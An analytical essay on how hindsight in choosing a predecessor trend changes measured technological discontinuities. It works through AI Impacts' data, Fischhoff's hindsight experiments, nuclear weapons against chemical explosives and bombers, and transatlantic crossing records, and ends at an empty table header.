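# Hindsight in choosing the trend a new technology is measured against

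## How a jump is measured, and where the choice of predecessor enters

A jump, or discontinuity, in a technology is progress well ahead of the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the number of years that actually passed. The trend comes from the record of an earlier technology, called the predecessor. Someone has to choose the predecessor, usually after the new technology has already succeeded. A different choice can change the size of the jump by centuries, or remove the jump entirely.

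AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence, collected such measurements between 2015 and 2020. Researchers disagreed about whether AI was likely to advance abruptly on the way to human-level ability, and the group wanted a baseline from older technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. The group traced the jumps to 63 events. Ten of these, including nuclear weapons at about 7,000 years, produced a jump of more than a century that was clear under any plausible reading of the earlier trend. Because the group looked for trends likely to contain jumps, it treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

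### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. A researcher picks a metric, gathers the best known value at each date, decides how fast the metric had been improving, and then applies this formula to each new value:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last value)

In the group's example, the last value was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the device is 95 years ahead. For a metric that grows by a steady percentage, the researcher calculates how many years of growth at the old percentage would bring the last value up to the new one, then subtracts the years that have passed.

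Jumps of ten to a hundred years count as moderate, and jumps of a hundred years or more count as large. The researcher calls a jump robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it meaningful. If a metric stays flat for a century and then rises by exactly the progress it missed, it shows no jump, because the formula subtracts the flat years.

The size of a jump is calculated by dividing by the earlier rate of progress, so the same device makes a larger jump if its predecessor was improving slowly. If the metric in the example had been gaining 20 units a year instead of 2, the device would have been 5 years ahead, too few to count.

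According to AI Impacts, that rate depends on a researcher's judgment of what the trend has been up to each data point. The researcher reconsiders at the next point, though the answer changes only occasionally. The researcher expects a straight line or an exponential curve and leans toward the exponential in ambiguous cases. The trend can start partway through the record. If a metric was flat from 1900 until 1967 and then became steep, the group might compare a value from 1992 with the trend since 1967. The rate is the average progress between the first and last points of the chosen stretch.

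When a faster period seems to have begun, the group starts a new trend at the period's third point, so it takes two jumps in a row to replace the old expectation. If a new technology begins the faster period, the group measures its first two records against the old technology's trend and later ones against the new technology's own trend.

### Two technologies on one graph

A lineage is a series of devices that people treat as one developing technology, such as ocean liners or jet aircraft. A paradigm is a shared working principle and way of solving problems within which a technology improves, such as piston engines or deep learning (training many-layered neural networks). A lineage's or paradigm's own curve plots only its own performance over time. The envelope is the best performance any technology has reached at each date, whatever its working principle.

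Suppose an old technology stands at 100 and gains 2 units a year, while a new one starts at 10 and grows by 25% a year. The crossing, when the new technology's curve overtakes the old one's, falls between year 11 and year 12. An entry threshold is a minimum on some other dimension that a technology must reach before its performance counts in the record. For instance, a fast vehicle sets no record on a course if it lacks the range to finish. In the last column of the table, the new technology does not reach such a threshold until year 15.

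| Year | Old technology | New technology | Envelope | Envelope with entry threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 93.1 | 120 | 120 |
| 11 | 122 | 116.4 | 122 | 122 |
| 12 | 124 | 145.5 | 145.5 | 124 |
| 13 | 126 | 181.9 | 181.9 | 126 |
| 14 | 128 | 227.4 | 227.4 | 128 |
| 15 | 130 | 284.2 | 284.2 | 284.2 |

The new technology's measured jump differs across three comparisons, although the engineering is identical in all of them. Against its own curve, the technology never jumps, because each year brings exactly one year's growth. On the envelope, the best value rises from 122 in year 11 to 145.5 in year 12. That gain of 23.5 units equals nearly 12 years of progress at the old rate, so the new technology arrives about 11 years ahead. When the entry threshold applies, the record rises from 128 in year 14 to 284.2 in year 15, a jump of about 77 years.

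The 11-year jump also depends on how often the data are sampled. With quarterly data, the envelope still bends at the crossing, but no single quarter of that year is as much as four years ahead. The 77-year jump remains under finer sampling because the new technology enters the record far above the old one.

In year 13 the envelope rises again, to 181.9. A researcher who keeps the old rate of 2 units a year finds a second jump, of about 17 years. A researcher who averages over the whole record since year 0, including the leap in year 12, gets a rate of 3.8 units a year and a lead of less than 9 years, which does not count as a jump. From year 14 the third-point rule allows 25% growth to become the trend, and measured against that trend, later growth shows no jump.

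An observer in year 10 who had followed both curves could have forecast the crossing to within a year or so, while one who had followed only the envelope would have seen a straight line and expected it to continue. But to follow both curves, an observer had to pick out the new technology while it was still behind, and in year 0 it had a tenth of the old one's performance. There may have been other technologies at that level that never caught up.

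A real envelope can contain several crossings, where one technology overtakes another. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* follows the record time for a journey around the Earth, which passed from ships and trains to aircraft in 1931 and to Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft in 1961. If progress is counted in days saved, the aircraft was 11 years ahead of the trend and Gagarin 1 year. If every halving of the time counts as equal progress, the figures become 40.5 and 27.5 years. The days-saved trend would soon have predicted negative travel times, which is a fair reason to distrust it. Sempere attributes the roughly exponential shape of the record to new technologies repeatedly overtaking old ones, and adds that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the gains in ship speed.

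### Where knowledge of the winner enters

A researcher who knows the outcome can let it influence which technology they name as the predecessor, which devices they include in the series, and when they say a new trend begins.

A researcher choosing a predecessor after the event naturally asks what the winner replaced, and the answer looks obvious because the replacement has happened. Beforehand, an observer might have had several candidates. Hindsight can make the jump look larger or smaller. The winner is likely to look abrupt if the researcher compares it with the technology it displaced, and gradual if the comparison is with its own early versions. It looks gradual in the second case only because hindsight has singled out the one small contender that kept growing. Historians have a related complaint about histories written from the winner's side, which they call Whig history.

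Even when everyone agrees on the metric, the size of a jump depends on which devices are counted. In AI Impacts' data, the Eiffel Tower of 1889 is about 10,000 years ahead of trend among the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead among the tallest freestanding structures in existence at each date. The all-time series keeps a structure's height as a record after the structure is gone, while the series of existing structures drops it, so three cathedrals lower than the all-time record could produce jumps of more than a century in the second series. The Washington Monument of 1884 is more than a hundred years ahead in the all-time series and not notably ahead in the series of existing structures. Two early New York skyscrapers, the Singer Building and the Metropolitan Life Tower, are each more than 300 years ahead among buildings but do not register as jumps among structures in general.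 All of these series are reasonable, so a person who wanted the Eiffel Tower to look revolutionary, or ordinary, could choose one that gave that result and still report every height correctly.

A data point far above the trend line may be an outlier or the start of a faster period, and a researcher can tell which only from later points. The third-point rule partly guards against hindsight in dating the start of a new trend, because it in effect makes the researcher wait as an observer at the time would have had to. But the researcher can still see the rest of the graph when judging which earlier stretch counts as the trend and whether the break from it is clear.

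### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Researchers who know an outcome will find it hard to ignore, even if they resolve to. The classic evidence comes from three experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original article, describes how students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One of the events was the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A "Before" group was not told how the war ended. Each of four "After" groups read one extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four groups received a false report. All the students then assigned probabilities to the four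 outcomes based on the passage and rated how relevant each fact in it had been.

Six versions of the experiment produced 24 comparisons between a group that had read about an outcome and a group that had not. In all 24, reading about the outcome raised the average probability participants gave it, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The largest difference was among English-speaking participants, who gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8% if they had not read about it and 57.2% if they had.

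The relevance ratings come closer to the problem of choosing a predecessor. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale. Those who knew no outcome gave it 4.28, those who read of a British victory 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory 4.11. They all read the same passage, but the supposed ending changed which parts of it seemed to matter.

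In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. This instruction made little difference. The students still gave the reported outcome a higher average probability than the "Before" group had in 13 of 16 cases. The average gap was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the original 10.8. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed that the others had given it a higher probability in 14 of 16 cases, with an average gap of 8.7 points.

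Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas records the other two attempts, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, as failures. The large successful replication is a good reason to take the effect seriously, but the 1975 percentages should not be applied to other settings.

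Fischhoff's participants were students with a short text and no method to follow, and none of them extrapolated a curve or chose a comparison technology. A researcher measuring a jump has dated figures and can write down the rules in advance. Changing one's mind after the event also does not have to be an error. Fischhoff concedes that no one can assign a correct probability to a unique war, and that someone judging its likelihood may properly learn something from how it ended. A researcher who learns from a device's success that its working principle was promising has learned something true, but would be wrong to suppose that people at the time could have known it.

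Experiments on hindsight show that knowing an outcome can change which earlier facts look relevant, and that an instruction to disregard the outcome may not restore the earlier view. That is a reason to prefer a predecessor that somebody named before the event over one that a researcher reconstructs afterwards, however carefully. We cannot tell from the experiments whether hindsight makes a measured jump larger or smaller, or by how many years. Fischhoff's effect makes outcomes look more expected than they were, which would favour smooth histories and small jumps. But AI Impacts found its cases by asking people for developments that might have been abrupt, which favours large jumps.

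### The Great Eastern: a predecessor chosen for its data

Researchers also choose predecessors because data on them exist. When the steamship *Great Eastern* first floated in 1858, she had roughly six times the volume of her largest rival. AI Impacts had no long data series for the largest ships of any kind, which would have been the obvious comparison, so it used one for the Royal Navy's largest class of sailing and steam warships, the first-rate ships of the line, from 1637 to 1876. Its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of an exponential trend through those warships in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (the weight of the ship).

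The group had an argument for measuring the *Great Eastern* against warships, even though she was a merchant ship. The size record for all ships can never be below the record for warships. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship was the liner *Persia*, which was only about 4% larger than the biggest warship. Because the overall record had never been below the naval one and was almost level with it by then, it cannot have been rising much faster. A complete series for all ships would therefore probably not have made the jump much smaller.

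The shape of the trend affects the result far more here than the choice of ships. The warship data also fit a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date, here about 1869. On that curve the *Great Eastern* is only 11 years ahead in tonnage. The lead could hardly be larger, because the curve passes every possible ship size by 1869. The group knows of no reason why ship size should grow hyperbolically, and real ship sizes must soon have fallen below a curve that goes to infinity, so 11 years is not obviously a better answer than 416.

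Sempere compared the *Great Eastern* with passenger ships, again because those data were the most convenient, and arrived at about 40 years. This is the time until another ship exceeded it in length, which the *Oceanic* did in 1899, so nobody could have calculated the figure in 1858. The 416-year figure, by contrast, is based only on earlier ships.

Neither comparison depends on knowing which technology succeeded. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been a commercial failure, and no line of giant ships followed it for four decades, so there was no successful lineage to trace back. Hindsight affected only the decision to study the ship, since Sempere remarks that it came to his attention because it was so surprising.

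## Nuclear weapons measured against chemical explosives

People often cite nuclear weapons as the clearest case of abrupt technological progress. AI Impacts' figure of about 7,000 years comes from comparing them with chemical explosives of the same weight. The jump probably shrinks to decades when measured by the damage one bomber could do, and it disappears when measured by the damage one air raid could do. The case is also a good test of whether the trend was chosen in hindsight, because physicists compared the bomb with existing weapons in writing several years before anyone built one.

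### The explosives series

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of that explosive, so TNT has a factor of 1. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* tracks this factor from about 0.5 for gunpowder, around the year 800, to about 4,500 for Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945. The last chemical explosive in the series is hexanitrobenzene, in 1942. A reference entry, *Hexanitrobenzene*, gives it a factor of 1.8.

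The 7,000-year figure can be calculated from these numbers. Between 800 and 1942, the factor rose from 0.5 to 1.8, which is 1.85 doublings in 1,142 years, or one doubling about every 618 years. Three years later, Fat Man raised the factor 2,500-fold, which is 11.3 doublings. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken nearly 7,000 years.

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, had earlier used the same method to get "something like 6000 years". She counted fewer than two doublings in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons and more than eleven when they arrived. At two doublings per 1,100 years, each doubling takes 550 years and eleven take 6,050, so rounding is enough to explain the difference between the two figures.

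AI Impacts left out many chemical explosives between gunpowder and 1942. This does not affect the calculation, which uses only the two ends of the chemical record, but the result depends heavily on which ends are chosen. When the group dropped gunpowder and fitted an exponential to the later explosives, it still found a jump of more than 3,000 years. A straight line from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene has the factor rising by about 0.0011 a year, which puts Fat Man about four million years ahead.

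Hexanitrobenzene is a questionable place to end the series. A rating for a pure compound does not show whether anyone could make it in quantity or fill a bomb with it, and AI Impacts does not discuss whether any army did. The group notes that the large "blockbuster" bombs of the Second World War apparently contained amatol, a mixture of TNT and the weaker ammonium nitrate. If only explosives that armies used in bulk should count, TNT is a better last point. The chemical trend then has a single doubling in 1,142 years, and Fat Man is 12.1 doublings above TNT, or nearly 14,000 years ahead. Removing hexanitrobenzene therefore doubles the jump in years, because it slows the trend and widens the gap between the last chemical explosive and Fat Man.

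| Chemical trend | Years per doubling | Fat Man's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, exponential | 618 | about 7,000 years |
| Gunpowder to TNT, exponential | 1,142 | about 14,000 years |
| Later explosives only, exponential | roughly 270 or more | more than 3,000 years |
| Gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, straight line | no fixed value | about 4 million years |

No reasonable choice of chemical explosives makes the jump small. Explosive power would have had to double about every nine years for the jump to represent less than a century of progress. But the trend is so slow that even modest improvements look large. A chemical explosive with a relative effectiveness factor of 2 in 1945, only 11% better than hexanitrobenzene, would have been about 90 years ahead of the trend. The figure of thousands of years comes from dividing the bomb's 2,500-fold gain by the average rate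 of progress over eleven centuries, so it depends on the choice of trend as well as on the bomb.

AI Impacts also points out a small bias in the other direction. It divides Fat Man's yield by the weight of the whole bomb but rates chemical explosives without their casings. Treating both the same way would make the jump somewhat larger.

### Measured in bombers

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, estimated the conventional force needed to do the same harm as the atomic attacks. Hiroshima would have required 220 B-29 bombers carrying 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of anti-personnel bombs. Nagasaki would have required 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons of bombs. The Survey assumed conditions like those on the days of the atomic attacks and the average accuracy of the American bombing force in the last three months of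 the war.

A single aircraft dropped each atomic bomb, so the damage one aircraft could do rose about 220-fold at Hiroshima. That is 7.8 doublings, compared with 11.3 in the explosives series. Converting doublings into years would require a record of how much damage one aircraft could do at each date, which the Survey does not provide. But the doubling time must have been far shorter than 618 years, because aeroplanes had existed for only about four decades. The Hiroshima bomb was about 23 years ahead of trend if the doubling time was three years, and about 78 years ahead if it was ten.

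Most of this reduction comes from choosing a young, fast-improving predecessor, and less of it comes from counting damage instead of energy. Fat Man weighed about four and a half tons and did as much damage as 1,200 tons of conventional bombs. That is about 270 times as much damage for its weight, or about eight doublings. If damage per ton of bombs had been rising as slowly as the strength of explosives, those doublings would still have taken about 5,000 years.

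The Survey's equivalents cover casualties as well as physical damage, and the casualty figures are uncertain. The Survey put the number of dead in the two cities at about 100,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020) reports that the most credible estimates cluster around a low of 110,000 and a high of 210,000. Even if twice as many deaths would have required twice as many bombers, correcting the death toll would add only one doubling.

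The atomic bomb can also be compared with a whole air raid. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers dropped 1,667 tons of bombs on Tokyo and burned about 15 square miles of the city. The fire at Hiroshima burned out 4.4 square miles, according to *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a companion to the Survey's report, so the atomic bomb did not destroy a larger area than any earlier single attack. Casualties are harder to compare because the two reports conflict. According to the companion report, Tokyo had no more deaths than Hiroshima and fewer injuries, but the Survey's summary gives about 185,000 casualties for Tokyo and at most 120,000 for Hiroshima.

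The Tokyo raid was unusually destructive. An attack of similar size on Nagoya two days later burned only 2 square miles. Over ten days in March, 1,595 flights destroyed 31 square miles across four cities. At that rate, destroying 4.4 square miles would have taken about 226 flights, close to the Survey's estimate of 220, although the Survey assumed heavier bomb loads.

The bombers' performance had also changed abruptly five months before Hiroshima. Until 9 March they had mostly attacked aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than a tenth of their bombs hit the target areas. They then switched to dropping incendiaries at night from about 7,000 feet. A researcher who treats the fire raids as the atomic bomb's predecessor is therefore comparing it with a method that was also new.

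The first nuclear weapons were no clear improvement in cost over chemical explosives. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb, once the factories existed, cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, over its first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The conventional price covers only the explosive material, and Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, adds that aircraft and crews appear to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. AI Impacts could not calculate a jump in cost-effectiveness because it lacked a long series of prices.

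### What physicists compared the bomb with in 1940 and 1941

Physicists compared nuclear weapons with chemical explosives from the start, which counts against the suspicion that AI Impacts chose this comparison because nuclear weapons went on to outclass chemical explosives. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, explained to the British government how a bomb might work. They estimated that it would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite, and expected the blast to destroy life over an area about the size of the centre of a big city. In the technical part of the memorandum, they estimated that a bomb with 5 kg of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium they proposed to use, would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* calls the 1,000-ton estimate very conservative.

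The MAUD Committee (1941), the British scientific committee that studied the proposal for a uranium bomb, concluded in July that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. To show what such an explosion would be like, it described the 1917 disaster at Halifax, Nova Scotia, where a ship carrying about 2,300 tons of explosives blew up and destroyed almost everything within three quarters of a mile.

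Four years before the bomb existed, the committee's figures already allowed a rough forecast of the jump. The committee expected the gun that would fire the two pieces of uranium together to weigh no more than a ton, and the uranium itself weighed very little by comparison. The whole weapon would therefore have had a relative effectiveness factor of at least about 1,800, which is a jump of about 6,000 years against the trend from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene.

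The bomber comparison is just as old. The MAUD Committee thought the bomb would be "considerably cheaper" than ordinary explosives for the damage done, but the costs of the first bombs do not support this. The committee attached more importance to three other advantages: the concentration of the destruction, the effect on morale and "the saving in air effort". The Survey's figure of 220 bombers measures that last saving.

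American scientists also used TNT as their standard. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that a kilogram of uranium-235 would release the energy of about 300 tons of TNT. It expected the kilogram to do only as much damage as 30 tons, because the explosion would be so brief that much of its energy would turn into heat. The committee still foresaw a 10,000-fold increase in the destructiveness of bombs. Starting from an estimate that destroying Germany's military and industrial targets would require 500,000 tons of TNT bombs, it calculated that 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235 would do the same.

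The use of weight as the denominator also predates AI Impacts. Before the first test, Groves, who was in charge of the Manhattan Project, reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that difficulties with one bomb design would mean "less explosive effect per pound of weight". Weight mattered to him because an aircraft had to carry the bomb.

Choosing chemical explosives as the predecessor did not require hindsight. Once somebody had proposed a bomb, they were the natural comparison, and people at the time also compared it with conventional bombing. Hindsight could have affected the rate of progress, however. The scientists of 1940 and 1941 compared the bomb with the explosives of their day, but calculating how many years ahead it was also requires knowing how fast explosives had been improving. AI Impacts supplied that rate some seventy years later, and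 chose to begin with gunpowder.

### What an observer in 1935 could have seen

Someone asked in 1935 which technological trend was about to break would have been much less likely to pick explosives. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, had publicly dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction soon afterwards, but he did not know of an element that would sustain one. Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium's, at the end of 1938. Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, dates the general belief among physicists that nuclear weapons were plausible to about 1939.

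Doubts continued after the discovery of fission. Frisch and Peierls began the technical part of their memorandum by acknowledging arguments that seemed to rule out a uranium bomb. The MAUD Committee started its work with "more skepticism than belief". Not everyone who took nuclear energy seriously had explosives in mind. As late as 1941 the committee understood that most of the American work was directed at producing power. Someone who foresaw the use of nuclear energy in 1935 might have expected a break in the trend for fuels rather than explosives.

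Before 1945, nobody had built a weak nuclear explosive and improved it year by year, so an observer also had no nuclear trend from which to forecast when nuclear explosives would overtake chemical ones.

Grace offers two reasons why the first nuclear weapon was so far above the chemical trend. The first is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the most energetic chemical in her table, stores 142. The least energetic nuclear material, tritium, stores more than 580,000, and uranium stores about 80 million. Nothing falls between the two groups, so a technology that moves from chemical to nuclear energy can make a very large jump.

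However, a large potential does not guarantee a large first step. Turbojet cars can in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines, but Grace notes that the first ones to beat piston-engined cars did so only narrowly. Her second reason, meant to explain why the bomb was different, is that a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material, below which the chain reaction dies out. Because of this threshold, on her account, the first nuclear weapons would have been powerful even after centuries of small-scale research.

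A commenter on Grace's post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with poor-quality plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much of its energy, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, which had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that such weapons may still be powerful for their weight, and that the question is whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build than a strong one.

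Frisch and Peierls had also considered weak designs. They calculated that a device using slowed neutrons would burst its container too early and release about as much energy as an ordinary high explosive. They also expected a bomb with 1 kg of uranium-235 to be about 500 times weaker than one with 5 kg, but they greatly underestimated the critical mass, so nobody could have built the 1 kg bomb they described. A weak first bomb would still have been a jump, though a smaller one, because chemical explosives had improved so slowly. For example, a one-ton weapon with the force of 10 tons of TNT would have been about 1,500 years ahead of the chemical trend.

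### A graph that makes the bomb look ordinary

Someone who wants to deny that nuclear weapons were abrupt can probably find a measure that helps, because there are so many to choose from. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a discussion with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who also work on the risks of advanced AI. Christiano had asked him for examples of similarly sudden impact other than nuclear weapons. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly gradually, as he thinks nearly all technologies do, and regards nuclear weapons as the outer limit of how sudden a change can plausibly be. Yudkowsky expects AI to change much more sharply.

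Yudkowsky asked in reply whether Christiano would like to dismiss the atomic bomb as well. He said it arguably did not change the outcome of the war or do much that large numbers of conventional weapons could not. He was sure that some graph would make nuclear weapons look like "business as usual", especially one showing destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry, including development, instead of destruction per bomb. Earlier in the discussion, in a dispute over the Go program AlphaGo, he had raised the underlying worry that people look back and adjust the metric until a surprising event seems predictable.

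The Survey's figures support his claim. Together, the two atomic bombs had the effect of about 3,300 tons of conventional bombs, or about 2% of the 160,800 tons that Allied aircraft dropped on the Japanese home islands during the war. The bombers dropped 42,700 tons in July 1945, and the plan was to reach 115,000 tons a month. Groves expected to have one bomb of the Nagasaki type ready every ten days from late August. Three such bombs a month would have equalled about 3,600 tons, or 3% of the planned conventional tonnage. Nuclear weapons would hardly have shown on a graph of the damage done each month by the whole bombing force in 1945.

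Christiano accepted that the bomb was a more abrupt advance than almost any other technology, but replied that it had still taken years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought that several more years and tens of billions more would have produced a significant, but not absurdly large, improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also did not think it was a coincidence that the bomb came from a country spending so heavily on weapons. He first said that the United States was practically outspending the rest of the world, then corrected this to about 35% of world spending on munitions. He said the Manhattan Project had taken only a couple of percent of total munitions spending.

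The corrected figures support his claim that nobody was likely to build the bomb cheaply on their own, since a couple of percent of wartime munitions spending was still an enormous sum. But they also weaken his argument, because if so small a share of the budget could buy a 2,500-fold gain in explosive power per kilogram, someone who watched total spending on weapons would have had little warning of how powerful the bomb would be.

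The rough equality of costs also does not show that weapons makers approached the bomb gradually. According to one theory of smooth progress, people carry out a project as soon as it becomes worth the money, so a new technology is never suddenly a great bargain. Grace doubts that this theory fits. Nobody had considered nuclear weapons in earlier years and rejected them as too expensive. Once governments took the possibility seriously, they were willing to spend a significant share of national income on it. She guesses that the bombs could have been much cheaper, and that the United States paid extra to have them sooner.

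Yudkowsky's imagined graph would accurately describe the bombing of Japan as a whole. It would be a poor guide to what one aircraft could now do to one city, which the MAUD Committee had thought most important. In 1941 the committee had already named the concentration of destruction and the saving in air effort, so someone can prefer those measures to total damage for a reason that does not depend on hindsight.

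### New physics and old trends

Another objection applies to any predecessor. If a device uses physics that no earlier device used, the record of earlier devices may not help predict how powerful it will be. Rob Bensinger and Rohin Shah argued about this in a later discussion, which Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published.

Bensinger imagined an alien who arrives in 1800 and announces that totally new physics will let people build bombs able to level a city. He thought the physics would determine whether such a bomb would also destroy the Earth. In his view, the history of ship and building sizes would be almost worthless as evidence, and so would the modest beginnings of the steam engine and the telescope. He compared anyone who relied on such facts to a bookshop customer who worries that the shop might not have a certain book because most shops do not sell books.

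Shah defended using other technologies as a starting point. If one technology in twenty had made a sudden leap that mattered to people, someone who knew nothing else about a new technology could start with a 5% probability that it would do the same, then revise the estimate as details came in. He compared this to guessing whether a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home. It is reasonable to bet against it because few people do, and to change the bet on learning that Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah thought "entirely new physics" was a detail that should change the estimate, but he would not discard the other cases completely, since unknown common causes might still be at work.

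Richard Ngo added that history can be informative even if explosives and telescopes have nothing physical in common. It may show that great leaps of insight are rare, or that people tend to exaggerate how different a new technology is from an old one. Bensinger answered that neither lesson would help much in estimating how much energy a nuclear bomb releases.

The documents of 1941 support Bensinger on that narrow point. Extending the chemical trend to 1945 gives an explosive with a factor of about 1.8. The MAUD Committee's figures, based on nuclear physics, imply about 1,800, and Fat Man reached about 4,500. The physicists did worse on practical matters. Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at about a pound, while the National Academy's committee could say only that it was probably between 2 and 100 kg. The MAUD Committee expected a plant for separating uranium-235 to cost about £5 million,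 but the Manhattan Project cost at least $20 billion in 2014 dollars, most of it for factories and nuclear material.

But Bensinger's example begins after the alien has announced the new physics. In 1935 nobody had announced any, and an observer wondering which technologies might leap ahead had little to go on except how often leaps had happened before. Shah's method suits that observer, and Bensinger's suits the readers of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. Shah eventually accepted Bensinger's latest account of the bomb and said they still disagreed mainly about whether human-level AI would involve anything comparable to totally new physics. He guessed that it would not.

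## Crossing the Atlantic by ship, aircraft, missile and telegraph

Unlike nuclear explosives, aircraft and rockets improved for years before they could cross the Atlantic. When they did, each broke a speed record held by a slower kind of vehicle and, like the telegraph, produced a jump equal to centuries of progress at the previous rate.

AI Impacts collected the fastest passenger crossings of the Atlantic since Columbus. It did the same for weapons in *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* and for short messages in *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. Until 1858 the three records were identical, since people, weapons and letters all went by ship. Four new carriers then produced the following jumps.

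| Year | New carrier | Record | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First telegraph cable | Messages | 2,085 years |
| 1866 | Second telegraph cable | Messages | 1,335 years |
| 1919 | Non-stop aeroplane | Passengers and weapons | 351 years |
| 1957 | R-7, a Soviet ballistic missile | Weapons | about 500 years |

The largest jump in the passenger record, 1,465 years, came from Columbus's second voyage in 1493, which was much quicker than his first. Technology had little to do with the improvement. AI Impacts attributes it to chance variation in crossing times, a more experienced crew, and Columbus deliberately heading for a place he had first found by accident.

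### The range threshold in 1919

In 1909 the liner *Mauretania* crossed the Atlantic at an average of 26.06 knots (a knot is 1.15 miles an hour). The ship still held the record in June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. For the flight to be 351 years ahead of the trend after a ten-year gap, liners must have been gaining only about 0.22 knots a year, which is close to the actual average for steamships between 1843 and 1909.

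The figure assumes that ship speeds rose in a straight line. They also fit steady growth of about 1.5% a year, and on that trend the flight was a little under 90 years ahead, just short of what AI Impacts calls a large jump. A straight line from Columbus's second voyage to the *Mauretania* would put the flight more than 1,600 years ahead.

Grace attributes the jump to the range of about 1,600 miles that an aeroplane needed before its speed could count. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which liners reached in 1909. She calculates that if the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, which is not enough to count as a jump.

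Her six-year figure depends on knowing how fast later ships were. Using only the records available in 1903, the usual formula gives about ten years, because the liner *Deutschland* had reached 23.06 knots in 1900 and three more knots represented about 13 years of progress. Ten years would have been a borderline case, and still far smaller than 351 years.

The Flyer's first flight covered about 120 feet. Over the next decade the fastest aeroplanes gained more than 8 knots a year, almost forty times as much as liners. These gains didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when aeroplanes had the range to cross and the record rose by all of the accumulated gains at once.

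An entry threshold does not always have this effect. The steamship *Savannah* crossed the Atlantic in 1819, and two steamers began regular services in 1838. One of these, the *Sirius*, averaged 8.03 knots and barely had the range, since it had to burn spare timber when its coal ran low. Sailing ships were still competitive, and one had crossed eastward, the easier direction, in just under 16 days in 1830. Steamships could therefore cross before they were clearly faster than sailing ships, and most of their later gains appear gradually in the record. Aeroplanes were faster than liners almost from the start but took 16 years to gain the range to cross.

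### The same flight compared with other aircraft

Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots, or 122 miles an hour, on their 1919 crossing. Maurice Prévost had flown at 126.6 miles an hour in September 1913, so the crossing was almost six years behind the trend in aeroplane speed records.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds no jump in 1919. Its only jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976 is one of 19 years in 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,132 miles an hour. Even that jump depends on counting only official records, as AI Impacts did, which leaves out the American experimental rocket aircraft. One of those had flown at 1,241 miles an hour in 1951, and another at 1,650 in 1953.

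Later aircraft also produced jumps in the Atlantic record, and each time a shorter-range aircraft had already flown faster.

| Atlantic crossing | Speed in mph | Jump in the Atlantic record | Official airspeed record first exceeded this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
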